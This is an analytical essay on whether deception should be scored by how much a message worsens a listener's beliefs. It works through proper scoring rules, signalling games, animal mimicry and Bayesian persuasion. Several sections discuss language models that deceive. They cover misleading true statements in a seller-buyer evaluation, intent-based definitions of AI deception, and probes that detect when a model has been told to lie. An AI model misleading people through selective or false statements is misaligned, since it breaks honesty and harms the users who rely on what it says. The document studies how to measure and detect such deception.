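# Should deception be scored by the harm it does to a listener's beliefs?

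## What does it mean to score deception by its effect on beliefs?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. Scoring deception by its effect on beliefs measures only one part of this definition, the listener's beliefs. It uses scoring rules that meteorologists developed for weather forecasts to calculate how much less accurate the listener's probabilities become after the speaker says something.

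A language model can mislead without saying anything false. *JANUS* (2026) tests models for techniques that people have long been known to use, such as selective emphasis and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). A model's intentions are also hard to establish. The best evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the speaker said, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model that only converses does little besides talk.

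### Four things one could measure

Suppose a house has a basement that floods in winter. The seller truthfully tells a buyer that there has been no water down there all summer. The buyer becomes fairly confident that the basement is dry and buys the house.

One could count the seller's false statements, but the seller's sentence is true, so the count would be zero. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used a count of this kind on conversations in which one language model plays a seller and another plays a buyer deciding whether to view a house. A separate model, which has the true facts about the house, judges whether each of the seller's utterances gives false information. An advantage of this count is that it requires no theory of anyone's mind. But it misses misleading truths, and Chen, Fang, Ji and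 colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, add that it has trouble separating deception from hallucination (a model's unintended fabrications), since both can produce false sentences.

One could instead look at what the speaker believed and was trying to do, such as whether the seller knew about the winters and talked about the summer for that reason. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a definition from Ward and colleagues that ties intention to behaviour. On their account, an agent intended an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some alternative policy would have suited the agent equally well. Suppose the buyer were certain to think the basement dry whatever the seller said. If the seller would then be just as happy to keep quiet, the seller made the remark to produce that belief. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional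 Language Statistics* that leaving intention out makes it harder to tell random falsehoods from misleading output that responds to rewards or instructions.

Measuring an effect on beliefs requires comparing the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker talks. Abdulhai and colleagues compute two measures of how a seller changes a buyer's beliefs. The first adds up how far the beliefs move at each turn, in any direction, so a buyer who learns the truth can score as high as one who is misled. The second, which they call belief misalignment, distinguishes teaching from misleading. It takes the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the facts after the conversation, subtracts the distance before it, and divides by the number of things the seller said.

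Finally, a change in the listener's beliefs may not change what the listener does. Suppose the buyer will go ahead if they think the basement is more than 70 percent likely to be dry. A remark that raises their estimate from 60 to 80 percent leads to a sale, while one that raises it from 80 to 90 percent makes their beliefs worse but doesn't change their decision. Chen and colleagues' definition of AI deception requires the listener to act rationally on a belief that differs from the speaker's, in a way that actually or potentially benefits the speaker. They present this as a way to avoid assumptions about intention, though it still requires knowing what the speaker believes.

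Which of these quantities deserves the name "deception" is a dispute of its own. They do come apart, as the basement shows.

### How a message moves a credence

A credence is the probability that a person or system gives to a claim. The buyer's credence before the seller speaks is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. To get from the prior to the posterior with Bayes' rule, the buyer also needs the seller's reporting policy, which is the (possibly random) rule that determines what the seller says in each state of the world.

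Imagine 100 houses like this one. Sixty have dry basements and 40 have wet ones. The sellers of 48 of the dry houses mention the dry summer, and so do the sellers of 12 of the wet ones. The remaining sellers say nothing about the basement. So 60 buyers hear the remark, and 48 of them are looking at a dry house:

$$P(\text{dry}\mid\text{remark})=\frac{0.8\times 0.6}{0.8\times 0.6+0.3\times 0.4}=0.8$$

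The remark raises the buyer's probability that the house is dry from 0.6 to 0.8. Silence should lower it to 0.3, because only 12 of the 40 houses whose sellers say nothing are dry. A correct Bayesian listener, who knows both the prior and the policy, updates by exactly these amounts. A naive listener takes the remark at face value, without considering which sellers would make it, and might go to 0.95.

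### Grading a credence

A loss is a number that grades a credence once the truth is known, with lower numbers for better credences. (Jones and Bergen observe that falsity is often hard to determine in practice. The difficulty affects any grading of beliefs as much as it affects a count of falsehoods.) The two losses in widest use have short formulas. Write $p$ for the credence that the basement is dry, and let $y$ be 1 if it is dry and 0 if it is not. The Brier loss, in the two-state form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give, is

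$$(p-y)^2$$

and the log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the credence in whatever turned out to be true: $-\ln p$ if the basement is dry, $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is wet. With the basement in fact wet, the buyer's Brier loss goes from $0.6^2=0.36$ before the remark to $0.8^2=0.64$ after it. The log loss goes from 0.92 to 1.61.

With several states (dry, damp, flooded) the credences form a list $p_1,\dots,p_k$ that sums to one, and if state $j$ is the true one the losses become

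$$\text{Brier}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-p_i)^2,\qquad \text{log}=-\ln p_j$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the true state and 0 for every other. This is the sum that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for the US Weather Bureau, and it runs from 0 to 2. For two states it comes to exactly twice $(p-y)^2$, a nuisance when comparing figures from different papers. The losses can also disagree. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, imagines colleagues who all give 0.4 to the eventual winner of a three-way election. One of them splits the rest 0.3 and 0.3, another 0.5 and 0.1. Their log losses are equal, at 0.92, but the Brier sums are 0.54 and 0.62, because the Brier loss also depends on how a person spreads credence over the states that did not happen. (Douven divides by the number of candidates, so the printed figures are a third of these.) Which loss suits the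 measurement of deception is a question for later.

Both losses are proper scoring rules. Brier's worry was that forecasters would state something other than what they thought in order to get a better grade, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". A loss is proper if nobody can expect to gain that way. In symbols, if $L(p,q)$ is the expected loss from stating $p$ when one's actual credences are $q$, then

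$$L(q,q)\le L(p,q)\quad\text{for all } p,q$$

and the rule is strictly proper if equality holds only at $p=q$. The check for the Brier loss takes one line. A buyer with credence 0.6 who states $p$ expects to lose $0.6(1-p)^2+0.4p^2$, which equals $(p-0.6)^2+0.24$ and reaches its minimum at $p=0.6$.

If the loss is instead the plain distance $|p-y|$, the buyer does best by claiming certainty, even though this loss looks just as reasonable. The expected loss is $0.6(1-p)+0.4p=0.6-0.2p$, which keeps falling as $p$ rises.

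A proper loss matters even when nobody is paying the buyer to report honestly, because an improper one can credit a speaker for damaging the listener's beliefs. Suppose 0.6 is the right credence on all the available evidence, and a seller raises the buyer's credence from there to 1. Under plain distance, the buyer's expected loss falls from 0.48 to 0.40, so the overselling counts as help. Under the Brier loss, it rises from 0.24 to 0.40. Belief misalignment, as Abdulhai and colleagues define it, uses plain distance.

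*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) and *Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025) treat scores as rewards rather than losses, which reverses the sign but changes nothing of substance. Wu's thesis also presents a result that links beliefs to actions. If someone acts optimally on their credences, their payoff is a proper score of those credences, and every proper score is the payoff in some decision problem. So for a listener who acts optimally on their beliefs, harm to a particular decision is belief harm under a loss fitted to that decision.

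### Calibration and refinement

Over many cases, credences can be poorly calibrated or poorly refined. A buyer is calibrated if claims held at 70 percent turn out true 70 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. Refinement is how far a calibrated listener's credences separate the true claims from the false ones. A buyer who says "60 percent" about each of the 100 houses is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one house from another. A buyer who hears out the sellers, and says 80 percent for 60 of the houses and 30 percent for the other 40, is also perfectly calibrated and knows much more about which claims are likely to be true.

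A proper loss measures both calibration and refinement. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that the classic decomposition of the Brier score holds for every proper scoring rule. When cases are grouped by stated credence, the average loss, minus the loss of a perfect forecast, is the sum of a calibration term (how far each stated credence lies from the share of true claims in its group) and a refinement term (how mixed the outcomes within each group are). Lower is better for both. The average Brier loss is $0+0.24$ for the buyer who says 60 percent every time and $0+0.18$ for the buyer who listens correctly. A naive buyer who says 95 percent where 80 is right, and 30 percent elsewhere, gets $0.0135+0.18=0.1935$. The naive buyer has the same information as the correct listener but reads too much into it, which adds 0.0135 to the loss.

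Calibration alone can be a badly misleading measure. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that had come out best on a calibration metric. On one standard image set, the method cut miscalibration, averaged over seven models, to about a seventh, but it more than doubled the Brier score, and accuracy fell from 95 to 89 percent. On a harder set, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 48.3 percent. A speaker can have a similar effect on a listener. A seller who talks a buyer out of commissioning a survey may leave the buyer perfectly calibrated, at 60 percent, but much less well informed than they would have been with the survey.

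### Three forms of belief harm

That last case depends on what the buyer would otherwise have believed. Belief harm is the listener's loss after the message minus the listener's loss under a stated baseline, so the choice of baseline greatly affects the result. For the wet basement, with the Brier loss, the remark's harm is 0.28 against the buyer's prior of 0.6. The harm is 0.55 against silence, which would have lowered the buyer's belief to 0.3, and 0.64 against full disclosure of the flooding.

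Weather forecasters make a similar comparison with skill scores, which compare a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast, typically the long-run climate record. Skill scores then divide by a further term, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting ratio is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Belief harm subtracts the baseline's loss without dividing. If the baseline is fixed in advance, this takes the same amount off the loss for every possible posterior, so a proper loss stays proper.

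Even after we choose the loss and the baseline, "the harm done by the remark" can mean three things. Here $p$ is the posterior, $b$ is the baseline credence, and $L(p,s)$ is the loss when the true state is $s$.

Realised harm is the change in loss in the state that actually holds:

$$L(p,s)-L(b,s)$$

An evaluator who knows the facts can compute this score for a single conversation. It doesn't depend on what the speaker knew, so a seller who sincerely believed the basement was dry gets the same score as one who had mopped water out of it in January.

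Speaker-expected harm replaces the truth with the speaker's own credences $q$:

$$\sum_s q(s)\,[L(p,s)-L(b,s)]$$

A seller who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the basement is dry, and who foresees that the remark will raise the buyer's probability of a dry basement from 0.6 to 0.8, expects to do harm of $0.3\times(-0.12)+0.7\times 0.28=0.16$. A seller who thinks the chance is 90 percent expects to help by 0.08, even if the basement later turns out to be wet. This form of the score depends on what the speaker believes but not on what the speaker wants.

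Policy-average harm is a property of the whole reporting policy. It averages over every state, weighted by how often that state occurs, $\pi(s)$, and over every message, weighted by how often the policy $\sigma$ sends it in that state:

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\sum_m \sigma(m\mid s)\,[L(p_m,s)-L(b,s)]$$

where $p_m$ is the posterior after message $m$. With the signs reversed, Wu uses the same average to measure what a forecaster gains by making the effort to find out more. Across the 100 houses the correct Bayesian buyer's average Brier loss falls from 0.24 to 0.18, so the harm is negative. The sellers' policy, taken as a whole, informs buyers.

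| Belief harm of the seller's talk, against the prior | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Realised, remark made, basement wet | +0.28 | +0.69 |
| Realised, remark made, basement dry | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Expected by a seller whose credence in "dry" is 0.3 | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| Averaged over the whole policy, correct Bayesian buyer | −0.06 | −0.13 |

The signs differ, although the remark and the buyer's way of reasoning are the same in every row. The choice among these forms of harm determines whether a listener who reasons correctly can be worse off for listening, and whether a true but selective report does damage.

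## Is making beliefs less accurate enough for deception?

Much of the work that defines deception by its effect on probabilities started with animals. A harmless snake with the colours of a venomous one misleads predators, but nobody thinks it intends them to believe anything. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted a theory of signals to cover such animals, and even bacteria, so in his 2010 book *Signals* he defined deception without mentioning minds.

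Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote Skyrms's definition of deception and then criticize it. For Skyrms, a message misinforms if it lowers the probability of the state that holds or raises the probability of one that doesn't. A misinforming message is deceptive if the speaker sends it systematically and benefits at the listener's expense.

With only two states, misinforming in this sense is the same as doing belief harm. If the basement is wet, raising the buyer's probability that it is dry from 0.6 to 0.8 misinforms the buyer and increases any reasonable loss. With three states, misinforming and belief harm can differ.

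### The third cup

Suppose the first of three states is the true one and a listener starts with credences of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Some evidence changes these credences to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). On Skyrms's definition, this evidence misinforms because it raises the probability of the second state, which is false. But evidence that returns the credences to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) also misinforms, because it raises the probability of the third state, which is also false.

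Two steps that each misinform can add up to an improvement. Moving further, from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), misinforms because the probability of the third state, which is false, rises from 1/5 to 1/4. But going from the starting point to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in a single step doesn't misinform, because the probability of the true state rises and the probabilities of both false states fall.

In another of Fallis and Lewis's examples, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you lift one. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so your credences go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Because your credence in the other wrong location has risen, seeing the empty cup counts as misinformation by Skyrms's definition, even though it only ruled out a false possibility.

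Their repair is to say that a message misleads if and only if it makes the listener's probabilities less accurate. That is realised belief harm, measured against the prior. The losses for the examples above, with the Brier loss summed over the states, are:

| Credences, first state true | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.38 | 0.69 |
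| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Fallis and Lewis don't commit to a particular measure of inaccuracy (they object to the Brier loss), but the last three rows are more accurate than the first by every measure that epistemologists have proposed. Skyrms's definition counts any move in the wrong direction, whereas a loss function lets greater accuracy about one state offset greater inaccuracy about another. This offsetting solves the problem of the cups but causes trouble later.

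### Ruling out accidents

Many messages mislead by mistake, so Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's condition that the speaker must benefit. If misleading the listener benefits the speaker, natural selection or learning will tend to reinforce the message, so the listener's less accurate beliefs are no accident. Fallis and Lewis drop the condition that the listener must lose out, because people tell white lies for the listener's own good and because the listener's loss doesn't explain why the speaker sent the message.

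Fallis and Lewis also think Skyrms measures the speaker's benefit badly. He compares the speaker's payoff with what the speaker would have got if the listener had known the truth. In their counterexample, a misleading message earns the speaker 4 and the truth would have earned 0, so the speaker seems to benefit. But the speaker could also have sent an uninformative message, which would have earned 12. The messages the speaker sends in that state earn 4.5 on average, so a population that learned from its payoffs would send the misleading one less and less often, which makes it look like a mistake. Measuring benefit therefore requires choosing a baseline, just as measuring harm does, and Fallis and Lewis offer no general rule for choosing it.

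They do have a clear case of deception. Imagine a species whose females come in three equally common types: land, amphibious and water. Water females can mate only in the water, which is worth 10 to both the female and the male. For the other two types, mating on the beach is worth 10 to the female and 8 to the male. Land females can also mate on land, and amphibious females in the water, which is worth 2 to the female and 10 to the male. Every other combination is worth nothing.

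If land and amphibious females send the same message, the male learns only that he has met one or the other. He chooses the beach, where he is sure of 8, over a gamble worth 5 on average. Skyrms called this deception, and used a variant of it against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. But the male's credences have changed exactly as they did with the third cup, so on the repaired definition the female has withheld information without misleading him.

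Now suppose that seven in nine land females say "land" and two in nine say "amphibious", while amphibious females do the reverse. A male who hears "land" from an amphibious female moves to (7/9, 2/9, 0). His Brier loss rises from 0.67 to 1.21 and his log loss from 1.10 to 1.50. He still chooses the beach, the female still gets her 10, and neither can do better by changing policy. This is deception by Fallis and Lewis's standard, even though the male knows the females' policy and reasons perfectly. (Over all his encounters the messages still improve his beliefs, as they must for a correct Bayesian listener.)

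### The firefly everyone expects

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes that *Photinus* females use to attract mates, and eat the males that come. Skyrms thought this was an obvious case of deception, but it may not count as deception under the repaired definition.

Davis works through a fictional version with numbers in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*. A male exploring a patch of forest gives probability 1/3 to a mate being there, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes him certain of a mate. When the first predator copies the flash, his Brier loss goes from 1.06 to 2, the worst possible, and his log loss becomes infinite.

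Over many generations the males adapt, until they respond to a flash as correct Bayesians would. A flash now rules out only the empty patch, leaving a probability of 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. If the flash comes from a predator, it has doubled the probability the male gives to the true state. His Brier loss falls from 1.06 to 0.89 and his log loss from 1.79 to 1.10. The flash has made his beliefs more accurate, even though he may well fly to the predator and be eaten.

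Fallis and Lewis accept this result. They say that the predator is sneaky, but that not all sneaky behaviour is deception. They could have avoided the result by also counting as deception any message that keeps a listener from becoming better informed. But most philosophers call that keeping someone in the dark, and distinguish it from deceiving them.

Davis is more interested in explaining an asymmetry than in saving the word "deceptive." We call the flash a mating signal that predators abuse, although "two-thirds mating signal, one-third lure" would describe its information better. Drawing on work by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, Davis argues that the flash gets its meaning from the cases where speaker and listener have a common interest. On this view, deception can't exist without honest communication.

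A commenter on Davis's post makes what seems to me the more useful point for scoring. The male approaches because his probability of a mate has gone up, and that probability has moved the wrong way. So the sign of the harm depends on which question we grade him on:

| Question, with a predator present | Change in Brier loss | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a mate, a predator or nothing? | −0.17 | −0.69 |
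| Is there a predator? | −0.50 | −0.69 |
| Is there a mate? | +0.67 | +0.69 |

Averaging over the whole reporting policy doesn't help. Before the mimicry, silence left the male unsure whether a patch held a predator or nothing. Afterwards, silence means the patch is empty. His average Brier loss on the three-way question of mate, predator or empty patch falls from 0.25 to 0.22, so by that measure the predators have left him better informed. But he can now sometimes tell predators from empty patches, neither of which would have attracted him before. He can no longer tell mates from predators, which he needs to do to decide whether to approach. On the question of whether there is a mate, his average loss rises from zero to 0.22. A belief score can reflect the damage here, but only if someone chooses the question with the male's decision in mind.

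Whether a lie makes beliefs less accurate can also depend on the choice of loss. In another commenter's example, a seeker is looking for something that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help, and one-third want to send the seeker the opposite way. If the thing is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the seeker's credence in south rises to 2/3, and the seeker sets off in exactly the wrong direction. But credence in north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3. The seeker's beliefs therefore improve by 0.29 under the log loss but worsen by 0.14 under the Brier loss, which also penalises the increased credence in south.

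### Putting falsehood back

Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds about mimicry. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they propose a new account of signal content, on which the mimic does mislead and deceive. *Propositional content in signalling systems* takes a related approach, defining a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where speakers send different signals in different states. On this definition, a predator's flash can be false however well the males have adapted to it.

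Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, go further and argue that deception depends on a trait's function, not on how it shifts probabilities. A deceptive trait has the function of making the listener represent the world falsely, which it does by partly copying something else. Monarch and viceroy butterflies, for example, look alike and both taste bad. A bird that sees a monarch assigns a higher probability to its being a viceroy, which is false, so Skyrms's rule would count the monarch's wings as misinforming, even though they only fail to show which butterfly it is.

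This account handles the firefly well, and it doesn't require the message itself to be false. Artiga and Paternotte describe a double bluff in which you distrust me, so I truthfully tell you that a road is dangerous to make you think it's safe. But applying the account requires saying what the listener's state represents, which can be as hard as finding out what the speaker intended. Graded belief also causes some difficulty, because a false forecast may only make you more confident of rain, without giving you a new belief. Artiga and Paternotte concede in a note that raising the probability of a false representation may have to be enough for deception, which would bring probabilities back into the account.

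### A fair bargain that contains misleading messages

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to judging messages one at a time. He returns to the mating game and treats the male and female as joint designers of a channel, a rule that turns states into acts. Their interests partly conflict, so they have to compromise. Among the efficient compromises, the female's average payoff ranges from 4.67 to 10 and the male's from 8.67 to 10. At the midpoint she gets 7.33 and he gets 9.33, which they might reasonably consider fair.

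The two sides can reach the midpoint if land females say "land" 30 percent of the time and "beach" otherwise, amphibious females say "water" 70 percent of the time and "beach" otherwise, and water females always say "water". The male follows the message he hears. When an amphibious female says "beach", his credences that she is land, amphibious or water become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which raises his loss by 0.31 on the Brier measure and 0.11 on the log measure. Because she gains from this, the message counts as deceptive both for Skyrms and on Fallis and Lewis's repaired test, even though it is part of an arrangement both sides could have agreed to. Averaged over all the messages, the policy lowers the male's Brier loss by 0.25.

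Martínez grants that misleading someone for gain captures much of what we mean by deception, but he denies that a deceptive message implies a manipulative speaker. The male also has power, because he can refuse to go to the beach. In one equilibrium he does refuse, and gets his best outcome to the female's detriment. Martínez argues that if the female manipulates the male in the equilibrium that suits her, then the male manipulates the female in this one.

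*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, Davis's reply, accepts most of this. A health agency might advise the public against buying masks because it wants to save them for doctors. If we treat its messages only as a channel from states of the world to actions, the agency may be doing its job well, and "dishonest" has no obvious meaning. But Davis still wants to distinguish messages shaped to reflect the parts of the world that matter to the listener's decisions from messages shaped to control those decisions. We can't draw that distinction from a single realised harm, because it shows only the effect on the listener, not what shaped the message.

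### What the speaker expects

We could take the speaker into account, without yet mentioning her intentions, by saying that she deceives when she expects her statement to make the listener more surprised to learn the truth as she sees it. "Surprise" here means log loss.

Let $q$ be the speaker's credences, $b$ the listener's before the statement and $p$ the listener's after it. A standard measure of how far the listener's view lies from the speaker's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

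$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

The part that depends only on $q$ cancels when we take the change in this distance:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)-D(q\,\|\,b)=\sum_s q(s)\,[-\ln p(s)+\ln b(s)]$$

The right-hand side is speaker-expected harm under the log loss. So for fixed $b$ and $p$, moving the listener's view away from the speaker's is the same as increasing how surprised the speaker expects the listener to be. The seller who assigns probability 0.3 to a dry basement, and expects to move the buyer from 0.6 to 0.8, expects to increase the divergence from 0.18 to 0.58. This increase of 0.40 equals the log-loss harm calculated earlier for the same seller. If the speaker is unsure how the listener will react, she averages over the possible reactions.

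The two descriptions give different answers when the listener knows something the speaker doesn't. Suppose a patient thinks two diagnoses equally likely and describes the symptoms to a cardiologist. The patient expects the cardiologist to become 95 percent confident in one of them, and to be right 95 percent of the time. The divergence between their beliefs then rises from 0 to 0.83, but the patient expects the cardiologist's surprise at the truth to fall from 0.69 to 0.20. Describing symptoms honestly to a doctor isn't deception, so expected surprise is the better criterion. To compute it, the speaker must consider that the listener's posterior may depend on the truth.

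The criterion applies to any system that models the world and its listener and uses those models to choose what to say, regardless of its goals.

### The case for intent

Philosophers who think that making beliefs less accurate isn't enough for deception usually point to honest mistakes. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann describes Mary, who thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong day. When John laughs at her for thinking so, she shows him the phone, partly because she hates being belittled. John comes to believe that it is Tuesday, but nobody would say that Mary deceived him.

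Thormann uses the case against two behavioural definitions. Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move listeners away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think, which is close to belief harm with an idealised baseline. Leonard Dung requires that the false belief serve the speaker's goals and that the behaviour occur for that reason. Mary satisfies both definitions, though Thormann notes that neither philosopher offered a full definition of deception, and that Dung gives more weight to beliefs in systems that have them. A language model could also satisfy both if it learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, told a user so, and supported the claim with a link. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly argues that a broad behavioural definition may be useful for classifying risks but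 can't establish whether deception explains why a model chose its answer.

Thormann's alternative requires three things. The behaviour must cause a false belief or prevent a true one. The speaker must believe the opposite. The speaker must also act from a desire that the listener hold the belief and a belief that the behaviour will bring this about. To avoid arguments about machine minds, Thormann weakens "belief" and "desire" to internal states that jointly steer behaviour and can combine in different ways to produce different behaviour. Even a thermostat has such states, since its temperature reading and target setting can vary independently, but it can't deceive anyone because it has no states about what others believe.

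Ward and colleagues (2023) test for intention by considering what the speaker would do if the outcome were guaranteed. This test also excludes accidents. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* explains that, under this test, an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome it has no influence over.

However, a system that reliably misleads people can hurt them whatever is happening inside it. Davis's *Algorithms of Deception!* describes a short program that reports every 4 it observes but only a fifth of its other observations. Each report is true and the program has no intentions, yet its audience comes to think 4s are about four times as common as they are. Thormann quotes and agrees with Tarsney's remark that a sufficiently persuasive system "poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head", but replies that a system which represents its listeners' beliefs can tailor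 its behaviour to each of them, so the stricter definition picks out the dangerous systems with fewer false alarms. That seems right about which systems to fear most, but it doesn't show that we shouldn't measure the harm the others do.

### Mistakes, failed lies and useful falsehoods

Scoring deception by the harm the speaker expects excludes honest mistakes without referring to intent. Suppose Mary is 95 percent sure that it is Tuesday and raises John's confidence that it is from 10 percent to 80. If it is not Tuesday, she increases his two-state Brier loss by 0.63, but she expected to reduce it by 0.70.

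The expected score also handles many failed lies. If the seller who thinks the basement is probably wet turns out to be wrong, the remark has helped the buyer, but the seller still expected it to do harm. A seller whose story the buyer doesn't believe also expected to do harm. Thormann, whose definition requires success, would call these cases attempted deception. It makes sense to report both the expected score, which measures the attempt, and the realised score, which measures the result. The expected harm is also positive in the double bluff about the dangerous road, although the sentence is true.

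A liar who expects nobody to believe the lie expects to do no harm to listeners' beliefs, but still knowingly says something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists whether lying is always a form of deceiving among the central questions in the field. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meanings of messages, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets them, and from damage, which depends on the consequences. Under that distinction, a score based on listeners' beliefs need not catch every lie.

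Scoring by speaker-expected harm can also be too severe. A doctor has to report a positive screening result to a patient. The doctor thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disease, but knows that the patient's estimate will go from 1 percent to 80 percent whatever explanation comes with the result. The expected harm is 0.48, even though the doctor doesn't want the patient to believe this and would be relieved if the explanation worked. Intent matters here because the doctor foresees the false belief but isn't trying to cause it.

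A teacher's simplification is harder to judge. Suppose a teacher says that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, knowing that they don't follow definite paths. A pupil who gave every claim a probability of 50 percent now gives 90 percent to this false claim and to some true ones, such as that nearly all the atom's mass is in the nucleus. The false claim adds 0.56 to the harm score, and each true one subtracts 0.24. The lesson is therefore harmful overall if the list includes one true claim (+0.32) but helpful if it includes three (−0.16). The result depends on which claims someone decided to include and how they weighted them.

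The intent-based definitions also disagree about the teacher. If the teacher wants the pupil to believe in the orbits for now, the lesson counts as deception under Thormann's conditions. It probably doesn't under Ward and colleagues' test, because the teacher would still want to give the rest of the lesson even if the pupil were certain to believe in the orbits anyway.

The hardest case for any belief score is a lie that makes the listener's beliefs more accurate. Alice believes there is an invisible dragon in her garage. Bob tells her, falsely, that dragons can't stand the smell of motor oil. Alice remembers the puddle of oil under her car and concludes that there is no dragon. If her confidence that the dragon exists falls from 90 percent to 10 percent, her Brier loss on that belief falls from 0.81 to 0.01. Bob foresaw all this and expected her loss to fall by about as much. His lie is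 therefore a large benefit by both the realised and the expected score.

We could add "dragons dislike motor oil" to the list of claims, but a big enough gain in accuracy about the dragon would still outweigh the loss on that claim. Bob is excused because the score lets gains offset losses, which we needed for the third cup. We could instead count every claim on which Alice's beliefs got worse, but that would be close to Skyrms's rule, which counts the empty cup against the speaker. Alice might also reasonably want Bob never to lie to her, even when a lie would improve her beliefs. A score of her beliefs can't express that preference, so we would need a separate rule about what Bob may say or try to make her believe.

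### Finding out what a model expects

To measure speaker-expected harm in a language model, we need to know what the model internally takes to be true and what it expects the listener to believe afterwards. Thormann reviews evidence on both. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can often tell true statements from false ones. Yang and colleagues found that when they told a model to lie, its late layers represented true statements the way they would otherwise represent false ones. Replacing that activity with activity from an honest run made the answers honest again. Zhu and colleagues trained probes that recover both what a character in a story believes and whether the belief is true.

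None of this yet shows that a model represents how its answer will affect the reader. Thormann suggests looking for such a representation at the end of a deceptive answer, then disrupting it to see whether the model gets worse at deceiving. Finding the representation would give evaluators much of what they need to estimate the harm a model expects to do. To show that the model intended the harm, they would also need to find that the disruption makes it worse at deceiving.

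## Can a listener who reasons correctly be harmed?

The male in the mating game knows the females' policy and reasons perfectly, yet an amphibious female who says "land" misleads him. But the females' messages improve his beliefs on average over all his encounters. More generally, a speaker can make a correct Bayesian listener much less accurate in particular cases, and can profit from doing so, but no speaker can make such a listener less accurate on average, whichever proper loss we use.

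### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists call the design of such policies Bayesian persuasion or information design. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty.

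The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law then requires him to report the result, whatever it is. He doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty when he chooses, and the judge knows what he chose. The investigation is therefore a reporting policy that the prosecutor, as the speaker, commits to in advance.

If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If it always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor's best investigation does twice as well. It reports every guilty defendant as guilty, and reports each innocent one as guilty with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, 60 get a "guilty" report, and 30 of those are innocent. The judge works this out:

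$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{"guilty"})=\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=0.5$$

That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge's rationality puts only one limit on what he can do, which is that her posteriors must average to her prior:

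$$\sum_m P(m)\,p_m=\pi$$

Here $P(m)$ is how often message $m$ arrives, $p_m$ is her credence in guilt after receiving it, and $\pi$ is her prior. Each term $P(m)\,p_m$ is the probability that the defendant is guilty and the message is $m$, so the terms add up to the probability of guilt. In the example, $0.6\times 0.5+0.4\times 0=0.3$.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker can produce any spread of posteriors whose average equals the prior. To produce the posterior $p_m$ with frequency $\tau_m$, the speaker sends $m$ in state $s$ with probability $p_m(s)\,\tau_m/\pi(s)$. For an innocent defendant and the message "guilty", that probability is $0.5\times 0.6/0.7=3/7$. The prosecutor can therefore choose the spread he likes best and then design an investigation that produces it. The judge convicts at a posterior of 0.5, so raising it to 0.8 gains him nothing, and neither does leaving her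 with some suspicion of a defendant she will acquit. Because the average is fixed at 0.3, either would reduce the number of convictions he can get. He therefore puts every posterior at 0 or 0.5, with 60 percent of them at 0.5.

The general method is to plot the speaker's payoff against the listener's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. The height of that curve at the prior is the most the speaker can get. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so the curve rises in a straight line to that point, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

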